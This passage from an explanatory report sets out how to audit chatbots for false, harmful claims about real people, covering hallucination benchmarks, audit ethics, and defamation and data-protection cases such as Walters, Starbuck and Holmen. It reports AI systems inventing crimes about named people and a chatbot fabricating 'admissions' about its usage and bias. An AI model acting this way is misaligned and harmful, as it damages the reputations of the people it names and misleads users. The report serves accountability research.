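One kind of error can also change without the other. Developers could train a model to decline questions about crimes but still guess birthplaces, which would leave its PersonQA score unchanged. A model could also get many facts about people right and still confuse their roles. ChatGPT might have earned full marks on a test question about the year of the bribery scandal Brian Hood exposed, even though it falsely claimed that he had gone to prison.

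### What OpenAI and Anthropic report now

By August 2026 OpenAI was testing factual accuracy on real conversations. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that month's update to ChatGPT, describes tests on three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access checks the responses for mistakes. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. These correspond to the claim rate and the answer rate, but they also include harmless errors.

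The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the others. OpenAI chose the prompts to be hard, and warns that the rates don't describe ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a single hallucination test, based on conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The second measure would suit an audit of accusations because it shows whether an updated model repeats a known falsehood.

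But a test built from earlier models' failures favours newer models. Two equally accurate models might each get a different 10% of questions wrong every time. If users of the first model flag its errors and the company turns them into a test, the first model will fail every question and the second only about 10%. OpenAI doesn't say which earlier models its users were talking to. If some were using Sol, the comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement.

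Neither card's hallucination section gives a separate figure for questions about people, so PersonQA has no visible successor. (OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so these results are for its previous generation.) According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, which presumably concern the material in the prompt. It also tests whether the model resists false premises, and Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Resisting false premises should help with questions such as "Why was Jane Doe convicted?", though the film experiments described earlier suggest that an auditor should test this directly.

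The announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows that a low reported error rate can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the web page. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% at first, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate is 66% lower than Sol's with the first pair of figures and 79% lower with the second.

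OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Noise of that size hardly matters for a score of 80%, but it is as large as Astra's entire error rate, and an audit of accusations will usually measure something even rarer. Knowing the number of test items would help readers judge the change, but the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give it. With 200 items, rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean about eight errors and four, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 errors and 100, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

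### AA-Omniscience

The most detailed current comparison of companies' models comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Software generated the questions from authoritative sources. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. A judge model compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

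The hallucination rate is

H = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the denominator. The rate therefore gives the chance of a wrong answer among the questions that the model failed to get right, which can be far higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. To convert one to the other, multiply by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly:

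Wrong answers as a share of all questions = H × (1 − accuracy)

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones), at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Fable 5.1 scored 46. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon came out later that month.

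These figures are enough to work out the rest for two of the models. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon's accuracy, c, satisfies c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, so c is about 59%.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | About 69% |
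| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% |

(The second row adds to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 was right more than two thirds of the time, but someone who read its hallucination rate as a share of all answers would think it was wrong more than two thirds of the time. The rate can also rise while a model improves. If a model goes from 50 correct answers, 20 wrong and 30 declined to 80 correct, 10 wrong and 10 declined, it gives half as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 50%.

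A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, far below the rates of the models that knew the most.

For people with almost no public record, though, the hallucination rate may be the more relevant of the two figures. It covers the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and that would be nearly every question about someone who hardly appears in the training data. The outcome then depends on whether the model declines or guesses. On that reasoning, Fable 5.1 would invent more about obscure people than Carbon. This is only a hypothesis, because the questions concern professional subjects rather than private individuals, and a public chatbot may have no instruction to decline when unsure.

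The test asks each question once. When a sample of models took it ten times, their overall scores barely changed, so one run is enough to rank them. But a single run can't show whether a model would repeat a particular wrong answer, which someone it falsely accused would want to know.

### AuthenHallu

Test questions written by software may differ from what people ask. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead labelled real conversations with 25 models, taken from a public collection dating from April to August 2023. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations, each with two questions and two answers. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%.

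That figure is sometimes a poor measure of false statements, because it includes 85 answers that conflicted with the user's request and nine that contradicted themselves or the conversation. When one user asked how to make amphetamines, for example, the model instead described what they are. Only 157 answers, about 20%, conflicted with facts. The models are also more than three years old.

The way the questions were selected makes the dataset especially unsuitable for estimating how common accusations are. Ren and colleagues dropped conversations in which the collection's creators had redacted personal names, and conversations that a filter had marked as unsafe. A question about a private person's criminal record could have been dropped for either reason. They then grouped similar questions from the remaining conversations and took those closest to the centre of each group, which favours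 typical questions over unusual ones.

Three human annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, with a kappa of 0.59, and one of them labelled the other 200. This moderate agreement on whether an answer contains any hallucination is a warning for auditors, who must also decide whether a claim is harmful and whom it concerns. The researchers then tried six open models as judges. The most sensitive caught 72% of the hallucinations, but only 54% of its flags were correct, even though hallucinations were common in this dataset.

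Related answers also reduced the effective sample size. The 251 hallucinations fell in 163 conversations, so 88 conversations had two. Applying the formula for within-person correlation to conversations gives an r of about 0.56, which makes the 800 answers worth about 510 independent ones.

### How close these tests come to an audit

| Measurement | Who or what it samples | What it asks | Answers per question | How it finds errors | Codes harm to people? |
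|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | People, chosen in an undisclosed way | Questions about public facts | Not stated | Comparison with known facts | No |
| GPT-5.6 August update | Difficult ChatGPT conversations | Users' own prompts | Not stated | Judge model with web access | No |
| GPT-6 Astra card | Conversations that users flagged | Users' own prompts | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions on 42 topics | Short factual questions | One | Judge model with reference answers | No |
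| AuthenHallu | 400 conversations from 2023 | Users' own prompts | One | Human annotators | No |

The most serious gap is in the last column. The companies and researchers could narrow it without collecting new answers by having coders mark which of the errors already found would damage a real person's standing. A count of such errors in OpenAI's flagged conversations wouldn't give a rate for the public, but it would show whether harmful claims make up one error in 50 or one in 50,000.

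Other studies have each met some of the requirements. WildHallucinations took its names from real conversations, NewsGuard compared innocent and leading prompts, and in MonperrusBench and the LMP2 study, people checked output about themselves. The Apertus developers' test for defamation of private people was the closest in subject, but they reported no rate. None of the studies of demographic differences measured false harmful claims.

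An audit that combined these parts would take a lot of work but no new technology. The most likely reason no one has done one is that claims about individuals are hard to check. A company can mark thousands of chemistry answers against a list of correct answers, but a claim that a nurse in Leeds lost her job may take a person an hour to investigate and still be labelled "unsupported".

### Whether the problem is shrinking

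The best evidence of a trend is indirect. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rate as the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. The number of wrong answers therefore fell by more than 40%. Together with OpenAI's own results, this makes it likely that the company's newer models state fewer falsehoods in general.

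Headline scores can overstate such progress. In November 2025 the best net score on AA-Omniscience was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, which answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% wrongly. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 43 on the original version of the test, with 67% correct. Subtracting the net score from the percentage correct gives about 24% wrong. The score was nine times as high, but the share of wrong answers had fallen by less than a quarter. Most of the gain came from questions that the older model had declined or only partly answered. Knowing more about subjects such as law or medicine does little to improve answers about a person on whom almost no information exists.

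A lower average error rate does not guarantee an improvement for people about whom a model already repeats the same false claim. A newer model can also do worse than an older one, as past PersonQA results show.

The number of false accusations could rise even as their rate falls. The number of harmful answers is the number of questions about people, multiplied by the share the system answers and by the share of those answers that contain a false harmful claim. The figures below are invented.

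| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about people | 100 million | 300 million |
| Share answered | 70% | 90% |
| Share of those answers with a false harmful claim | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Answers with a false harmful claim | 350,000 | 540,000 |

In this example, the answers became much more reliable, and harmful answers fell from 0.35% to 0.18% of all questions, including those the system declined. The number of harmful answers still rose by more than half, because people asked three times as many questions and the system declined fewer of them.

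More refusals lower the number but also mean fewer useful answers. Companies have reasons to reduce refusals, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits had stopped declining to answer altogether by 2025. Better retrieval removes the need for some guesses, but it also lets a chatbot answer questions about obscure people that it would otherwise have declined, with a risk of namesake errors and role reversals. AA-Omniscience can't measure either effect of retrieval because it tests models without tools.

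The number of people harmed depends on how the errors are spread. If the 540,000 false answers in the later year were stable falsehoods, each repeated to 100 users, they would concern 5,400 people. If they were random errors, they could concern almost 540,000 people. As use grows, more users see each stable falsehood, while random errors affect people whom the system had previously described only accurately.

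## Legal and ethical duties, and how results are reported

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the auditor's questions produced 50 answers with false, harmful claims about 12 people. None of the 12 had agreed to take part, and the chatbot might never have generated some of those claims if the auditor had not asked. The auditor now has a file that links real names to invented crimes, and a leak could hurt those people as much as the chatbot's answers to the public do. Publishing the file would also put the auditor at risk, because anyone who republishes an AI-generated falsehood may face a defamation claim, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

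### Limiting the harm an audit can do

Asking everyone for consent first would turn a random sample into a group of volunteers and bias the rate. An auditor who goes ahead without consent needs someone independent, such as a university's ethics committee, to judge whether the study is worth the risk. In the United States, the committee may decide that the federal rules on human subjects don't apply, since the auditor never contacts the people on the list and may collect only public information about them. Those people face the same risk whether or not the rules apply, so the auditor should ask for a full review in either case.

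Malicious prompts need the closest review because they can produce a smear that is ready to share, such as a false news report of Jane Doe's arrest. Auditors can limit these prompts to invented names and to volunteers who have agreed to them, but the resulting rate will describe only those groups.

Every question also sends a name, and perhaps a town, to the company that runs the chatbot. The auditor should turn off any setting that lets the company train on the conversations. If a judge model from another company labels the answers, that company receives the accusations too. Running an open model on the auditor's own computers avoids this.

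Few people on the team need to see both the names and the accusations. The limits below are a working convention, and a committee may set stricter ones.

| Material | Who can see it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Key that links each number to a name | Two named members of the team | Two years after publication |
| Full answers and retrieved pages | Coders, and outside reviewers who sign an agreement | Two years after publication, unless an accused person needs them as evidence |
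| Real criminal records found during checks | The coders who confirm the label | Once both coders agree on the label |
| Labels and counts without names | Anyone | Never |

Deleting the models' answers conflicts with reproducibility, because nobody can relabel them afterwards. Keeping them for two years gives critics time to check the work. A longer period would help later researchers but increase the risk of a leak.

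Removing the name from a published example may not be enough to hide the person's identity. If a report describes a false abuse claim about a court reporter in a small town, local readers may recognize the person, and others could find the name by entering the town and job into the same chatbot. The auditor should paraphrase the claim, leave out such details and merge very small groups. A published name could also appear in later chatbot answers. Bing, for example, cited Jonathan Turley's article about a false accusation against him as proof that the accusation was true.

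### Telling the provider

The provider should receive the full results, including names where it needs them to find the fault, because only the provider can change the system. If it fixes an error or blocks a name halfway through the audit, later answers will come from a different system than earlier ones. Waiting three months to report a recurring murder accusation would keep the data more consistent, but it would leave the accused person exposed in the meantime.

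A rule written in advance can settle when to report a claim. For example, the auditor might report a claim immediately if it is at severity level 4 or 5, the coders have confirmed that it is false, and it recurs in follow-up questions. All other claims can wait until data collection ends. If a claim is reported early, answers about that person from before the report still count toward the audit's results.

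The auditor should use the company's official complaint channel and keep the receipt. The date a company learned of an error can matter in court, so a message to the wrong address may weaken someone's case. Before the Munich lawsuit discussed below, the publishers sent Google a letter and an email. According to the judgment text carried by PPC Land (2026), Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. The publishers used the form, and Google then asked for more information.

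Reporting a name also has a downside for the person named. OpenAI's filter on Brian Hood's name blocked harmless answers as well as false ones. Hood might reasonably prefer that to false claims that he was convicted of bribery, but someone whose work depends on being found online might not.

### Telling the person concerned

The main argument for telling people is that they can't respond to a claim they don't know about. Someone who knows can warn an employer, complain to the company or see a lawyer while there is still time. In England, for instance, people normally have only one year to sue for defamation. Keeping a file of accusations against someone and hiding it from them is also hard to justify.

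There are serious practical arguments against notifying the person. The message may cause distress over a claim that appeared once and will never appear again. Finding a private address means collecting more personal data, and a relative or colleague who opens the letter could spread the accusation. The claim might also be true, in which case the auditor would be confronting a stranger with an old conviction. The person may also have no good remedy, as Martin Bernklau found when his complaints about Copilot achieved little.

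In deciding whether to tell someone about a false claim, auditors should give the most weight to how often it recurs. If it appears in 30 of 50 follow-up answers, the next employer who asks about the person will probably see it, and the person has a strong reason to want to know. If it never recurs, notifying the person may do more harm than the chatbot's answer did. When a claim is serious and recurring, and the coders have confirmed it is false, the auditor can send a short message saying that a study found an error about the recipient. The message should not repeat the error, so that the recipient can decide whether to see the details. Volunteers can make that choice when they sign up.

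### Terms of service and data-protection law

Breaking a website's terms of service is a smaller legal risk than it once seemed, at least in the United States. Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the federal computer-crime law because they feared prosecution for testing job sites with fake profiles. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a website's terms is not a crime under that law. A company can still close the auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Using the API avoids the usual ban on automated collection, but the auditor should check whether the API's terms restrict testing or publication.

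In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including false information. The auditor therefore needs a legal basis for holding the models' answers, such as a public university's research task or a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to the people concerned. Article 10 sets a stricter rule for data about criminal convictions and offences, which an auditor may process only under official control or where EU or national law permits it with suitable safeguards. This rule clearly covers a real conviction that a coder finds, and arguably covers an invented one too. The details vary by country, so an audit of people in several countries needs legal advice in each.

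The GDPR eases some duties for research. Normally, anyone who obtains personal data from a source other than the person must inform that person, usually within a month. Researchers don't have to do so if it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the study, but they must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing a notice about the audit. They may also keep data for longer than usual. These exemptions depend on safeguards such as replacing names with numbers, and researchers still need a legal basis for using the data. Large-scale use of data about criminal convictions or offences requires a written risk assessment before the work begins.

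The GDPR's duty of accuracy applies to the auditor as well as to the chatbot company. An auditor can accurately record that "the chatbot stated that Jane Doe has a conviction", but a spreadsheet with "fraud" beside Doe's name is inaccurate. Every copy of the claim should therefore keep the label "false".

### *Walters v. OpenAI*: warnings, fault and damages

A defamation case usually depends on what one person read about another, so a rate measured across many answers may matter little. The case of Mark Walters, a radio host, is an example. ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

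The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was newer than its training data, as well as OpenAI's general warnings. He knew that its output was sometimes made up. He also had the real complaint to check against, and within about 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

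Walters also failed to show fault. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes the judge's reasoning on negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had not done it, but he offered no evidence of either.

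As a public figure, Walters would also have needed to prove actual malice, which in US law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. In a passage quoted by AEI, a think tank, the judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output "would probably be false". Finally, Walters admitted that the answer had caused him no actual damage.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited guidance. The ruling came from one state trial court and concerned one unusually well-informed reader, Riehl. An employer who reads a summary above a list of search results may know much less about such errors than Riehl did.

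### *Starbuck v. Google*: notice and disclaimers

On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made about Starbuck between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims of a conviction for assault, sexual abuse of a minor and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

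The ruling decides very little about liability. At this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, and in Delaware a case can proceed if success is merely possible. For this motion, Google also assumed that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck still has to prove that other people received the statements and that the Google staff responsible for them acted with actual malice.

Google relied on *Walters* and on its disclaimers. Adams answered that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas there was no evidence yet of which warnings Google had shown to people who read about Starbuck. Jimmy Keene's suit, which alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as a convicted murderer, involves a similar dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on a little-known news site, a federal judge in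 Illinois let part of the case proceed in September and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. An auditor can help with such questions by saving a screenshot of each answer that contains a false, harmful claim, including any warning and where it appears on the page.

Starbuck's case also differs from Walters's because he says he warned Google. Its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. The letters' contents are not yet in evidence. If they described the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, they could support a finding of actual malice. Quinn Emanuel cautions that courts usually judge fault at the time of publication. But a chatbot that repeats a claim after a warning makes a new statement each time, so dated answers from before and after the warning could be important evidence.

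Another US defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for content that others provide, but whether it covers AI-generated content is still unsettled. Eugene Volokh argues that it doesn't, according to the summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview about the Starbuck case. Quinn Emanuel treats the question as open. Google did not cite Section 230 as a ground when it asked Adams to dismiss the suit.

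### Why a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence

Some of Starbuck's allegations rely on output from Google's chatbot. He says this output included admissions that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while arguing that the chatbot constantly made things up about him. Adams declined to rule out the admissions before the parties had gathered evidence, and wrote that the court could examine the circumstances later.

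An auditor should not use a model's statements about its own usage or training as data. A user who asks a model how many people have seen a lie is likely to get a number, but even a precise one, such as 2,843,917, doesn't show that anyone counted. The model can't look the figure up unless the software gives it access to usage records. It usually can't inspect the decisions its developers made during training either.

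An auditor can expose an invented figure by asking the same question in 20 new conversations, then asking it about fictional people. If the number changes each time, or if the chatbot also reports millions of readers for someone who doesn't exist, the figure does not come from a log. If the number is stable, the auditor still needs to confirm it against the company's records.

An auditor can combine audit results with the company's logs to estimate how many people saw a claim. If a false conviction appears in 60% of the audit's answers about someone and the logs show 200 similar questions from the public, about 120 of the answers to those questions probably contained it. The estimate is reliable only if the auditor's questions resemble the public's and the system didn't change in the meantime.

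### The Munich and Hamburg rulings

German courts have considered whose statement an AI answer is. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ruled against Google in a case brought by two publishers. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that AI Overviews had linked the publishers to scams and confused them with other, dubious companies.

German law has long treated a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm from the pages it lists. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court instead held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons: AI Overviews use their own words, they included claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims with nobody to sue.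 The published headnotes of LG München I add that Google can't rely on the protections that EU law gives to hosts and search engines.

Google argued that users know AI text can be unreliable and can follow the links to check it. The court rejected this argument, partly because the summaries read as self-contained statements. It also noted that Google could at least have compared its summaries with their source pages. An auditor who saves those pages can make the same comparison.

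The court issued a temporary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law doesn't require fault for such an injunction, so a single false statement can be enough and the overall error rate matters little. Google said the case involved "specific and narrow errors" and announced in June that it planned to appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses this judgment and one that a Berlin court issued days later, and treats the responsibility of AI search providers as an open debate.

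A Hamburg court took a similar view of Grok, which had falsely claimed on X that a German association received government funding. According to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, the operator is liable when such statements are publicly accessible. That entry is a short AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of the court's exact reasoning. The public-access condition still matters because Grok's posts on X are public, while most chatbot answers reach only the person who asked. Both German cases concerned organisations, and neither settles what a private individual would have to prove.

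### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the duty of accuracy

People can also complain under data-protection law, which doesn't depend on reputation or fault in the same way. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT invented the crime but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

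The complaint relies on Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. noyb argues that a disclaimer can't replace this duty. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. These are noyb's arguments and not a regulator's findings.

A central dispute is what there is to correct. The model may make up the murder claim while generating an answer, leaving no stored record for an engineer to delete. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a model itself contains personal data must be decided case by case. But an answer that names Holmen is personal data whatever the model contains. Blocking his name would stop that answer without making the underlying system more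 accurate.

Holmen needs only the answer about himself to complain about inaccuracy. A rate could help a regulator decide whether the company has taken every reasonable step and how large a fine should be. The GDPR makes the number of people affected relevant to the fine, so the person rate is more useful for setting it than the answer rate.

### Whether a known error rate shows negligence

Under the reasoning in *Walters*, a known error rate doesn't prove negligence by itself. Every chatbot makes some errors, and a company whose chatbot has a 0.5% error rate may have been careless or may have already done everything practical. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Google says it works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. A system could meet that goal and still produce thousands of false accusations.

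A comparison is more informative. Suppose an auditor asks two chatbots the same questions about the same people and finds answer rates of 0.5% and 0.1%. If both decline about equally often and give equally useful answers, the second result suggests that a lower rate is achievable. A claimant could then ask what precautions the second company took and why the first did not take them. Such comparisons have a problem, Goldman notes, because a company as large as OpenAI may in effect set the industry standard by which a court judges it.

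An audit could also supply evidence, which Walters lacked, that a company had reason to doubt its model's accusations. Suppose 60 of 10,000 answers about private people contain an accusation, and 50 of those accusations are false. Only 0.5% of the answers contain a false accusation, but five in six accusations are false. A company with that result would have reason to think that any new accusation against a private person was probably false, and could add a check before displaying it. Whether a court would accept this as knowledge about a particular answer is untested, and a claimant who is a public figure would also have to connect that knowledge to the responsible staff.

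Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an analysis by two lawyers at White & Case, recommends testing models before release for false output about individuals, keeping detailed logs, and correcting errors quickly after a complaint. The lawyers expect courts to treat inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. Companies may worry that measuring the rate of false output creates evidence against them, but on this view the main danger is finding a serious error and not correcting it.

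Any error rate used in court also has to be measured on the kind of request in dispute. A rate for "Who is Mark Walters?" would be weak evidence of how foreseeable an error was in a summary of a lawsuit.

### What to report

Lawyers, journalists and companies will quote an audit selectively, so the main result should appear with the facts needed to interpret it. The checklist below is filled in for an invented audit of nurses that has the same counts as the earlier example.

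| Item | Entry for the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Population | Nurses licensed in one country |
| Frame | 1,000 people drawn at random from the national register |
| Prompt | "Who is [name] from [town]?", in a new conversation each time |
| Dates | 1 to 14 March 2027, in random order |
| Version and settings | Consumer app, version 4.1, web search on, memory off; control questions showed no change |
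| Repeats | 10 answers per person; within-person correlation 0.4 |
| Answer rate | 50 of 10,000, or 0.5% (95% interval 0.2% to 0.8%, from resampling people) |
| Person rate over 10 answers | 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.6% to 2.1%, exact binomial) |
| Labelling error | Two coders checked all 145 flagged answers (kappa 0.77) and found no missed claims in 1,000 unflagged ones, so the judge may have missed up to about 30 |
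| Unsupported claims | 30 further answers, not included in the rates |
| Refusals | 800 answers, or 8%, included in the denominator |
| Severity of the 50 answers | Level 2: 14; level 3: 16; level 4: 13; level 5: 7 |
| Safeguards | Ethics approval, deletion date, and who received notice of the errors |

The two intervals cover only sampling error. Even without sampling error, the 30 claims the judge may have missed could raise the answer rate to 0.8%, so the report should state the labelling error next to the intervals.

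A headline such as "Chatbot accuses one nurse in 80 of wrongdoing" would mislead, because it leaves out the ten answers per nurse and some of the claims, such as an invented bankruptcy, don't allege wrongdoing. A correct statement of the main result is longer:

> Between 1 and 14 March 2027, we asked version 4.1 of the chatbot "Who is [name] from [town]?" ten times about each of 1,000 nurses drawn at random from the national register. We confirmed false harmful claims in 0.5% of all answers, counting refusals as answers (95% interval 0.2% to 0.8%). The claims affected 1.2% of the nurses (95% interval 0.6% to 2.1%).
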